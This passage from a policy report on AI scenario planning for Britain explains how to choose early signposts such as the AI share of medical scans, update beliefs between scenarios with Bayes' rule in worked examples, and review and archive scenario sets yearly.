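The capability measure comes last because progress in the two slow British scenarios doesn't slow until after 2028. Until then, access and adoption are better guides. Each signpost also has to come early enough to act on. If the ministry needs more radiologists in 2034 and training takes five years, a reading at the end of 2029 is too late.

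A good signpost is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. The effect on someone's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading in scenario A / chance of the reading in scenario B)

Suppose an AI share of scans below 5% has an 80% chance in a slow-adoption future and a 20% chance in a fast one, a ratio of 4. An official who thought the two futures equally likely should, after seeing such a share, give the slow one 80%. A colleague who had given it only 10% should move to about 31%. They still disagree, but both have moved toward the slow future by a rule they accepted beforehand. AI improves in all five British scenarios, so a new AI record on a medical exam has a ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of which one is coming.

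A set of scenarios needs a date for revision. The Government Office for Science warned that parts of its first scenarios might soon become dated, and the work was already about a year and a half old when it was published in April 2025.

A yearly review seems sensible while AI is changing this fast, with an extra one whenever a signpost crosses its threshold. The reviewers can retire scenarios that events have made obsolete and replace them with others in the same part of the range. They should also reopen the record of omitted scenarios, with at least one person present who argued for keeping them. The old set should stay available with its original numbers, because a team that overwrites its past scenarios can't find out which futures it tends to miss.
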